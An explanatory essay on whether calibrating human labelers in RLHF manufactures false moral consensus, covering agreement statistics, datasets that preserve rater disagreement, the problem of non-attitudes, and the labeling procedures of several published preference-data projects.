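# Does Calibrating Human Labelers Manufacture False Moral Consensus in Feedback Data?

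## Labelers, agreement and what a false consensus would be

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays people, known as labelers, annotators or raters, to compare or grade an AI model's answers, then trains the model to write more of what they liked. Developers often calibrate labelers first by having them read guidelines, do practice rounds, get feedback and discuss the cases where they differ, until they apply the scale in roughly the same way. Calibration improves the data if the labelers differed because somebody misread the guidelines, but if they differed because they hold different moral views, it may leave a record of moral agreement that they don't share, and the model would learn from that record.

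### One letter, from labeler to reward model

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is finished with her mother and wants the harshest possible letter saying so. The model produces two answers, one with the harsh letter and one with a milder draft and a suggestion to wait a week before sending anything. A labeler reads both and picks the better one, and that choice, stored with the request and the two answers, is a piece of preference data. On a safety project, the labeler might see only the harsh letter and give it a safety label of acceptable or harmful.

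The assistant learns from these records indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the developer uses the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, that gives any answer a single score for how good it is. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Labelers never saw most of these answers, so a decision about one letter to one mother can shift the scores of letters to fathers, brothers and former friends.

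People disagree about such letters, or at least about the priorities behind them. CBS News' *More than half of Americans have had a falling out* reports a June 2021 poll of 2,037 US adults. Among people who had never had a long family rift, 48 percent put being true to yourself first and 52 percent put keeping up the relationship first. Among people who had been through a serious falling-out, 63 percent put being true to yourself first. In 2025, YouGov found that 16 percent of US adults were estranged from a parent. The 2021 question was about priorities in life, not AI, and someone can put family first and still think that an adult is entitled to her letter. But a pool of labelers probably contains both views, in proportions that depend partly on the labelers' own families.

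### Why projects want agreement

Part of the reason is money. Lambert puts the cost of doing human data well at hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The first weeks go to "further calibration", and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Having three people judge every item roughly triples the bill for labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) describes the common alternative, in which all the labelers work on a shared set until they agree well enough, and then each may work alone on a separate portion. After that, only one person judges each item, and nobody learns whether a colleague would have judged it differently.

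Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling teams. Several of the ten thought that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but their downstream task required a single label for each.

People also treat agreement as a sign that the instructions work. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the standard reasoning that labelers who consistently agree probably understand the guidelines in the same way, while low agreement may mean that the task is ambiguous, several readings are valid or the work is inconsistent. Agreement is also easy to compute because it needs no answer key. Most of the people Harvey and her colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders would otherwise doubt their data, although several said that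 it doesn't guarantee correct labels.

Trying to raise agreement can change what a project measures. One interviewee was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and her team decided to code longer stretches of text to raise agreement. A sexual remark that a lawyer made three times then counted only once, though the interviewee knew that repetition matters to a listener. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe an older case in which researchers at UCLA sorted television programs by violence. The coders agreed well, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds to calibrate labelers, but they warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively.

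### How to measure it

Take two invented labelers, Ruth and Joel, who mark ten of an assistant's answers.

| The assistant's answer | Ruth | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| How to track an ex-partner's phone in secret | harmful | harmful |
| Encouragement to stop taking insulin | harmful | harmful |
| The harsh letter to the mother | harmful | acceptable |
| A recipe for plum jam | acceptable | harmful |
| Six routine answers | acceptable (all six) | acceptable (all six) |

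Joel clicked the wrong button by mistake and has no objection to jam. The two labelers agree on eight answers out of ten, so their raw agreement is 0.80.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most of the answers are acceptable and even careless labelers would often match. The usual correction, which Menzner and Leidner give in general form, is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Expected agreement is calculated from the pool of all twenty labels. Six of them are "harmful", a share p of 0.3, so two labels drawn at random from the pool match with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Corrected agreement is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most widely used measures, also adjusts slightly for sample size. It multiplies the expected disagreement of 0.42 by 20/19, which gives an alpha of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect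 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

These coefficients can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. If Ruth and Joel had each marked just one answer harmful, but not the same one, raw agreement would still be 0.80. But p would be 0.1, expected agreement would be 0.82, and the corrected figure would fall to −0.11. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.76 for the same twenty labels. Menzner and Leidner say that such coefficients measure different things, and that nobody should choose one after seeing which gives the best-looking result.

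A more basic limitation is that no agreement coefficient can show whether a labeler corrected a mistake or gave up a moral view. If Joel corrects his misclick on the jam in the table, agreement rises to nine out of ten and alpha to 0.75. If Joel's misclick stays and Ruth instead drops her objection to the letter after a talk with a senior labeler, both figures rise to the same values.

### Where different labels come from

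Joel's mistake with the jam was a slip, because he knew what he thought but recorded something else. Tiredness and haste cause slips, and a second look usually catches them.

Labelers can also read the scale or the guideline differently. Ruth may take "harmful" to cover hurt feelings, while Joel reserves it for danger to life or health. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the same point about "helpful", which labelers may take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Such people could agree completely about the letter and still label it differently. Discussion is a good remedy and can raise agreement a lot. For *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark on school science materials, coders who extracted scores and reasons from existing reviews began with 60.6 percent raw agreement and a corrected figure of 0.227. After they worked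 out shared decision rules, two of them reached 95 percent and 0.858 on lessons they coded later. The reviews already contained the scores, so it's hard to see what moral view anyone could have lost.

Sometimes the item leaves out a fact the labeler needs, such as what the user's mother did. When YouGov asked people why they were estranged from a parent, 34 percent cited physical, emotional or sexual abuse, and 31 percent cited lies or betrayal. A labeler who pictures abuse and one who pictures a quarrel over a wedding are judging the letter for different situations, and training them on the scale won't supply the missing fact. The project could add the fact to the request or drop the item. It could also tell everyone what to assume, but then the labelers would agree about a case that the user may not be in.

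The remaining source of disagreement is values. Even with the same facts and the same understanding of "harmful", Ruth and Joel may disagree without either having made a mistake that training could fix. Ruth thinks a child owes a parent some gentleness even when ending the relationship, while Joel thinks an adult may end a relationship in whatever words she likes.

Calibration is meant to correct slips and different readings of the scale, but in practice disagreements don't come sorted by cause, and the same meeting deals with all of them. Harvey and colleagues draw up a similar list and separate unclear instructions from differences in values and beliefs, but they suggest the same remedies for both, which are to improve the instructions and refine the categories. For the letter, that would mean writing a rule that settles the matter one way. The labels would then agree, but Joel would still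 hold his original view.

### The charge, claim by claim

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, come close to this accusation when they write that preference datasets flatten diverse perspectives into "artificial consensus". But they are criticizing aggregation, in which a project collects several labels for an item and keeps only the majority choice or the average. A project can undo that by publishing the individual labels, as the HelpSteer2 team later did for its public preference dataset. Calibration happens earlier, so if Ruth gave up her objection before she recorded her final label, publishing every label won't recover it.

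Forcing labelers to pick a single winner can also hide their acceptance of other answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many answers as they liked, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, at least two answers each won a majority. But participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80 percent of prompts. The study does show that labelers often accept an answer that a forced choice would record as the loser. Ruth and Joel might each find both replies to the daughter acceptable.

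For calibration to manufacture a false moral consensus, four things have to be true, and researchers can test each one separately.

1. Labelers hold different moral views about some items before anyone calibrates them. Disagreement as such is easy to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found it in 39 percent of the pairs in one public dataset and 24 percent in another. But most of it involved matters like length, level of detail or a vague request, so the moral share is much smaller than the totals suggest.
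2. Calibration shrinks the moral disagreement in the labels. This could fail: Joel might master the scale and go on marking the letter acceptable.
3. The labelers' private judgments don't change to match, or change only under social pressure. A private judgment is what a labeler would answer alone and unobserved, with nothing at stake.
4. The reward model learns the result as consensus, and scores the letter as if everybody agreed about it.

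The claim about private judgments is the hardest to test, partly because some labelers may not have had any. A labeler who had no view of the letter before the meeting did not give one up there. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

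The claim about the reward model seems to hold even without calibration. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favor one answer about as decisively when people are divided as when they agree. Calibration may do little extra harm with these models, since training flattens the disagreement anyway. It would matter more for the reward models Zhang and colleagues built to predict a spread of opinion, because those need divided labels to learn from.

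### What the labelers agree about

When Ruth and Joel both end up marking the letter harmful, their agreement could be any of three different things.

The agreement could be about what a rule requires. If the guideline forbids messages written to wound a private individual, Joel can mark this letter harmful because the rule covers it, even if he thinks the rule is bad. In prescriptive labeling, the project wants labelers to apply its rule whatever they think of it, so Joel has done his job. His label is misleading only if someone later treats it as his opinion. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional labelers follow such instructions or their own values.

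False consensus could mean agreement only in public answers. Joel says "harmful" in the meeting because the senior labeler did, or because he wants to keep the work, but he would answer differently at home. If the project presents his label as his own view, the consensus is false in the plainest sense, because the labels agree more than the private judgments of the people they are taken to represent.

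Or the labelers could come to agree in their private judgments. Ruth might point out that the user is writing in anger and can't unsend a letter, and Joel, who hadn't thought of that, might change his mind. Their agreement would be real, because Ruth gave Joel a good reason and his label would reflect what he now thinks. A project that forbade such conversations would get less considered labels.

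The label may still misrepresent a wider public. If half of the people who will use the assistant side with the daughter and haven't heard Ruth's argument, a unanimous "harmful" is a poor estimate of what they think. A developer could reasonably want the view people would reach after thinking the matter through, but the label may not reflect that either. Ruth and Joel reached their view with Ruth making the case. If Joel had been more persuasive, the same meeting might have ended in a sincere and unanimous "acceptable".

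## Why labelers disagree before any calibration

Calibration can only remove moral disagreement that already exists. Measuring that disagreement requires many uncalibrated labels for each item. Most safety datasets keep only one label per item, but a few research teams have collected dozens and published them all.

### Datasets that keep the disagreement

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the US rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The instructions defined only the ends of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. Participants rated everything else by their own values and judgment. The team had used a language model to write graded versions of thousands of requests, from harmless to plainly harmful, and mostly kept those from the middle. Participants disagreed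 most about requests in or slightly above the middle of the range, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a similar dataset, DIVE, from AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24, but the team had picked images that an earlier panel of raters trained in safety policy had disagreed about.

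The DICES dataset has a smaller and a larger version, both containing conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the smaller version. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compared eight datasets, including the larger version. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) had the largest rater pool, with people in 21 countries rating social media comments.

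| Dataset | What people rated | Items | Raters | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluriHarms | Requests to an AI | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| DIVE | AI-generated images and their prompts | 1,000 | 637 | about 32 |
| DICES-350 | Chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 | 123 |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 990 | 119 | about 52 |
| Davani and colleagues | Social media comments | 4,554 | 4,309 | about 30 |

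All of these collections lean toward borderline or provocative material, so people probably disagree less about an assistant's everyday answers.

### Misreadings and hard texts

Some of the disagreement in these datasets has little to do with morals. Oesterling and colleagues looked for its sources in DICES by training a small model for each rater to predict that rater's labels from simple rules about what a conversation contains. They then compared each rater's rules with the rules that best reproduced safety experts' labels.

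Some raters misread the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging what the user had said, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attributed these objections to the policy, which did not clearly cover either situation.

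But a rater who thinks that a chatbot shouldn't let a bigoted remark pass has a moral view, and a clearer policy would have to accept or reject it. Oesterling and colleagues concede that this blurs the line between unclear wording and different values. They also found differences between groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the earth was flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call that unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. These examples illustrate each cause but don't show how much of the total disagreement each accounts for.

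Labelers can also disagree because a text is hard to interpret. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied labels for the moral values that a text appeals to, such as care or fairness. Features of the text, including its complexity and emotional tone, explained about 18 percent of the variation in disagreement for tweets, 10 percent for Reddit posts and 3 percent for a set of arguments. Irony raised disagreement in the tweets and Reddit posts. Two labelers who share the same idea of what is fair can still disagree about whether a sarcastic tweet appeals to fairness.

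### What a rater's background explains

If disagreement came mainly from the values of different communities, a rater's age, gender, ethnicity or country should predict a good deal of it. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, the only ones out of 1,062 candidates that recorded both demographics and geography. They started from a model with four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

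Strictness here means how far a person's ratings generally sit above or below other people's. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model reduced the unexplained variation in strictness by 5.25 percent on average. Cultural zones, which group countries largely by how their residents answered the World Values Survey, reduced it by 5.08 percent when added instead. Together they leave roughly 90 percent unexplained. Culture improved the predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, so its effect seems to be real but small.

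The gaps between groups in DIVE are small too. A randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. When Rastogi and colleagues instead asked raters how harmful other people would find the image, the first two figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53. So a project can narrow the gap between groups before any calibration, just by asking raters to guess what others think.

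In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had ten demographic facts and 21 psychological measures for each rater, including moral values and empathy. These traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3 percent, partly because some requests are much worse than others, and differences between raters can't explain that. The traits would explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters than of the total variance.

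Averages can also hide items that divide people sharply. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items qualified. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the more secular countries marked it harmful, but all five from a more traditional group did. The 10 percent figure is rough because a group could count with only three raters, so some items may have qualified by chance. A stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3 percent.

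A more serious limitation of the four-part model is that it can't separate moral disagreement about a particular answer from mistakes. In the invented table of ten answers, Ruth and Joel each marked three harmful, so they would count as equally strict in the model. Their disagreement about the harsh letter to the mother would end up in the remainder, together with Joel's misclick on the jam. A small demographic effect therefore shows that moral views, if they are behind the labels, vary a great deal within each group, not that moral disagreement is rare.

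### Moral values as predictors

Davani and colleagues had each participant rate 40 comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale and then answer 36 questions measuring six moral values. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, while countries accounted for 2.9 percent and world regions for 0.7 percent.

Two of the six values helped to explain the differences between regions: Care, which is about sparing others physical and emotional harm, and Purity, which is about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. The questionnaire also ran from 1 to 5, so even the widest possible gap in Care would mean a difference of only about half a point in the ratings.

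This evidence links labels to moral values, but only weakly. One possible explanation is that moral values have little to do with most labels. Another is that the questionnaire is too general to pick up the views that matter for a particular item. Ruth and Joel could both score high on Care while Ruth thinks of the mother who will open the letter and Joel thinks of the daughter who needs to send it.

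Unclear terms don't explain all of the regional differences either. Davani and colleagues gave half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among those participants, but still significant.

Where a company recruits can also change the mix of values among its labelers. *D3CODE* (2024) sorts raters into six clusters by their moral questionnaire scores. The cluster that endorsed all the values most strongly came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, while the one that endorsed them least came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the region around China.

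A prediction test in PluriHarms gives better evidence that individuals have steady views of some kind. Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 how one person had rated 100 of the requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. If raters differed only through random slips, a person's own ratings would be no better a guide than the group's average. However, some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to give high ratings, a habit that calibration could correct without changing anyone's moral views.

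### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Moral disagreement is easier to recognize when raters explain their reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, including messages about suicide, psychosis and eating disorders. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists.

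These raters had already had some calibration, having spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or noise, was between 0.087 and 0.295 on the eight criteria, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The raters disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about answers on ADHD (0.46 points).

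Agreement was lowest on boundaries and disclaimers, meaning how clearly an answer states the AI's limits. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. In the interviews, Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional, because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy.

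Jafari and colleagues call this disagreement normative, meaning that the psychiatrists differed about what an AI ought to do. They argue that the psychiatrists had already practiced with the scales, that each had a coherent clinical philosophy that matched their scores, and that no further fact could prove one of them right. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A longer discussion might have produced more agreement, but the researchers suspect that some of that agreement would have been conformity.

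The case is strong for boundaries, where 163 out of 170 is hard to explain by carelessness. A critic could answer that the psychiatrists merely read the criterion differently, and that one more sentence in the instructions would have resolved the disagreement. That sentence probably would have brought their scores together, but it would not have settled whether Expert C was right to want the reminder.

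The other criteria are less clear. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every criterion, but later treat high scores for harm as meaning more harm, so the disagreement about harm is hard to interpret. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how consistent each one was. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found reasons for their scores only after giving them. With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, the study shows that such disagreement can happen among experts, but not how common it is.

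### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers who defend disagreement ask how to represent different preferences without first checking that the labels record preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer and give examples from PluriHarms and from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored a chatbot's replies.

- A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.
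- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot, from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. A chatbot repeated the user's message word for word, and one rater scored this 1 and later 47.
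- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, although it may still be somewhat unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by giving people the same item again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two answers, and checking whether people answer related items similarly. Somebody with a real view should mostly pass. A labeler who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way would also pass, so these tests can't replace clear instructions.

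In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they looked only at cases where the scores differed, these figures don't show how often labels in general reflect no opinion. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. That result follows partly from the researchers' definition, because they called something a non-attitude when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it.

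People's scores for more serious items can change when the request is reworded. PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent. In 71 percent of cases, people scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, but in 17 percent the scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. Without the second request, the score of 100 could have been mistaken for a firm moral judgment.

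Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6 percent of harm verdicts flipped when they removed inconsistent raters, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. They judged inconsistency from the spread of each rater's scores, not from repeated or reworded items. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

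But requests on the same theme can deserve different scores, and PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests. A rater who carefully distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for methods would get a higher ratio than one who scores everything about self-harm at 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed on 17 requests when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Those add up to 28 of the 150 requests, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure seems to combine the two filters. Most of the requests were borderline, and panels from a random half of the raters would probably have changed some verdicts too.

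The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the combined labels too permissive. But if their ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish between requests, filtering by it would remove many of the more permissive raters along with the careless ones. The remaining labels might agree better because the filtering had removed one side of a moral disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

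Their broader argument survives these problems. Even a small share of non-attitudes is enough to show that a label can change without the labeler losing a moral view. If Joel's label for the letter changes from Monday to Thursday depending on which family he pictures, a guideline that settles it replaces only a passing impression. If he gives the same label on both days for the same reason, the guideline may overrule something he believes. Asking him only once before calibration isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

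## How RLHF and safety datasets calibrate their labelers

Most published procedures for labeling AI answers follow roughly the same sequence, although few projects use every step.

1. Recruitment: the project hires labelers, sometimes after a screening test.
2. Guidelines: labelers read definitions and instructions.
3. Worked examples: they study items that come with the correct label and a reason.
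4. Pilot round: they label a shared batch alone.
5. Discussion: they go through the items on which they differed.
6. Pass mark: only people who match the project's own labels often enough continue.
7. Monitoring: the project keeps checking agreement during the main work.
8. Adjudication: a vote, a conversation or a senior person settles what is left.

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly all of this. The benchmark tests AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and counts a tutor as unsafe if it does the student's thinking. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" A tutor that replies with the full solution fails, even though the solution is correct. The labelers checked the test questions. Six undergraduates judged whether each one was scientifically sound and realistic. Three doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each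 one invited the kind of harm the researchers had assigned to it, and 24 online workers did a simpler version of the same task.

The students and online workers all read definitions of 11 kinds of risk, with three worked examples of each: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They then labeled a pilot batch alone (30 items for the students, 15 for the online workers) and discussed their disagreements. The online workers did this in a shared document, where a moderator replied to them. To start the main task, labelers had to match at least 80 percent of the gold labels, which the project had fixed in advance. A separate ten-item test had the same pass mark, and 24 of the 33 online recruits passed it. When two students disagreed during the main task, they talked it over, and a senior researcher decided if they couldn't agree. For the online workers, a majority vote of three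 settled disagreements.

SafeTutors is a test set, not training data for a reward model, but a preference project could use the same steps. If the harsh letter to the mother were one of its borderline examples, Joel would read the official answer before he labeled anything, and he would probably hear it again in the discussion. The pass mark alone would put little pressure on him. He could miss six of the 30 pilot items and still pass, so if only two or three were morally contested, he could keep his own view on all of those.

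### Agreement with the researchers

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the labeling company Scale set the correct labels by teaching the task to a few trusted labelers and collecting benchmark items on which several of them agreed. An item that divided them could not become a benchmark. Labelers had to pick the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25 percent agreement. Pairs of labelers agreed 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. It also describes how OpenAI's next project tried to do better by staying in close contact with its labelers.

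For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training. After some of the comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

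The team kept in contact with labelers during the main work. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's items came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement and show labelers where they had differed. Labelers discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room, and a few had video calls with researchers about disagreements. The team fired the lowest performers.

On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The margins of error overlap, but the labelers had apparently come about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another. The researchers agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. It is unclear how much discussion raised agreement, because Stiennon and colleagues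 give no figure for the same comparisons beforehand, and the researchers may already have agreed on many of them. Labelers were also mostly judging whether a summary was clear, accurate and true to the post, and learning to spot an inaccurate summary doesn't require giving up a moral view.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others, and the reward model did not improve. Those labelers' choices may have contained useful information, or the gain in quality may have been too small to make up for the lost data.

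*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers instructions, but with labels for harm as well as quality. The team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text. This meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political content. The researchers had flagged the same text, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75 percent of the time. They set the same soft cutoff for ranking answers by quality. They also graded how candidates responded to sensitive requests and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

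Screening of this kind can narrow the range of moral views without changing anyone's mind. If the researchers labeled a cruel letter to a parent as sensitive and Joel didn't, he would be slightly less likely to get the job. The labelers they hired would still give sincere private judgments, but the researchers would have chosen them partly for sharing their own. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists agreement with other labelers and with experts as the two standard screening criteria.

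The contractors who passed OpenAI's test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a second group from the same suppliers that had taken no test. The groups may have judged different answers, and the test selected for agreement with the researchers, which is not quite the same as agreement among contractors. Still, these figures are no evidence that the screening produced consensus.

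The instructions probably mattered more. The contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ruth should have preferred the harsh letter under the training instructions, because the user had asked for it. Joel might have had to prefer the milder draft under the evaluation instructions, which listed kindness and respect under harmlessness. Their labels could therefore have changed between the two stages without either of them changing their mind.

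But the evaluation instructions also told labelers to use their best judgment and, in borderline cases, to ask which answer they would rather receive themselves. That mixes prescriptive labeling with descriptive labeling, in which people report their own view. The finished label doesn't show which one a labeler was doing. All 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey said the task had been clear from the instructions. The survey also covered pay and enjoyment, but the published questions don't include one about whether the labelers thought the instructions were right.

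### Light instructions and a later filter

Anthropic did much less to align its labelers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) largely let people decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a diverse set of labels would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Labelers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Their instructions did include the advice that "lying isn't helpful".

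The team read samples of labelers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote well, expecting them to judge well too. It did not select labelers based on agreement. A shared Slack channel handled questions about pay and other problems. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the labelers', the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

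This is the closest any of these company projects came to recording private judgments, but it is not a survey of the public. When the team decided whom to keep, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The team also dropped every comparison in which the labeler had chosen the weakest available preference. If Ruth thought the two replies to the daughter were nearly equal, her doubt would not appear in the dataset. The 63 percent agreement rate also doesn't show why labelers and researchers differed.

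For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta went back to detailed rules. Its labelers made more than 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For the safety data, they chose the better of two answers and recorded whether each was safe. Meta left out every comparison in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers.

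Suppose Joel recognizes that the harsh letter breaks Meta's safety guidelines but honestly reports that he thinks it is the better answer. Meta's filter removes his comparison. Many of the excluded comparisons may have been simple mistakes, and few people would object to discarding a labeler's preference for bomb-making instructions. But the filter doesn't distinguish mistakes from considered objections. The published breakdown covers only the comparisons that Meta kept, so it doesn't show how many the filter removed.

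### What happens to borderline cases

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) measured how often chatbots offer comfort in place of practical help. The two of them scored 4,134 answers from 18 models on scales from 0 to 3. They calibrated on ten shared answers, then scored the rest separately in batches of at most 20. They discussed scores only when they differed by two points or more, with the aim of reaching consensus. They averaged their two scores for the published rates, so they did not have to resolve smaller differences.

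Ariel and Laban's main question has a moral side. In one example, a user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A chatbot advises taking a day or two to process the shock and talking to someone the user trusts. Raters mentally delete the purely supportive sentences, and since almost nothing practical remains, the answer gets the worst score for displacement. Ariel and Laban accept that some users might prefer this answer, but they score it against the user's stated goal, so a rater who thinks frightened people need comfort first has to set that opinion aside.

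The two authors agreed well on this scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Weighted kappa is another measure of agreement corrected for chance, and it treats large gaps as worse than small ones. Ariel and Laban point out that two people who designed a scoring system together are almost bound to agree, so they had two outside raters use it to score 191 of the answers. The raters reached 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the authors. This is good evidence that people can learn the scoring rule, but not that they would have given the same scores without it.

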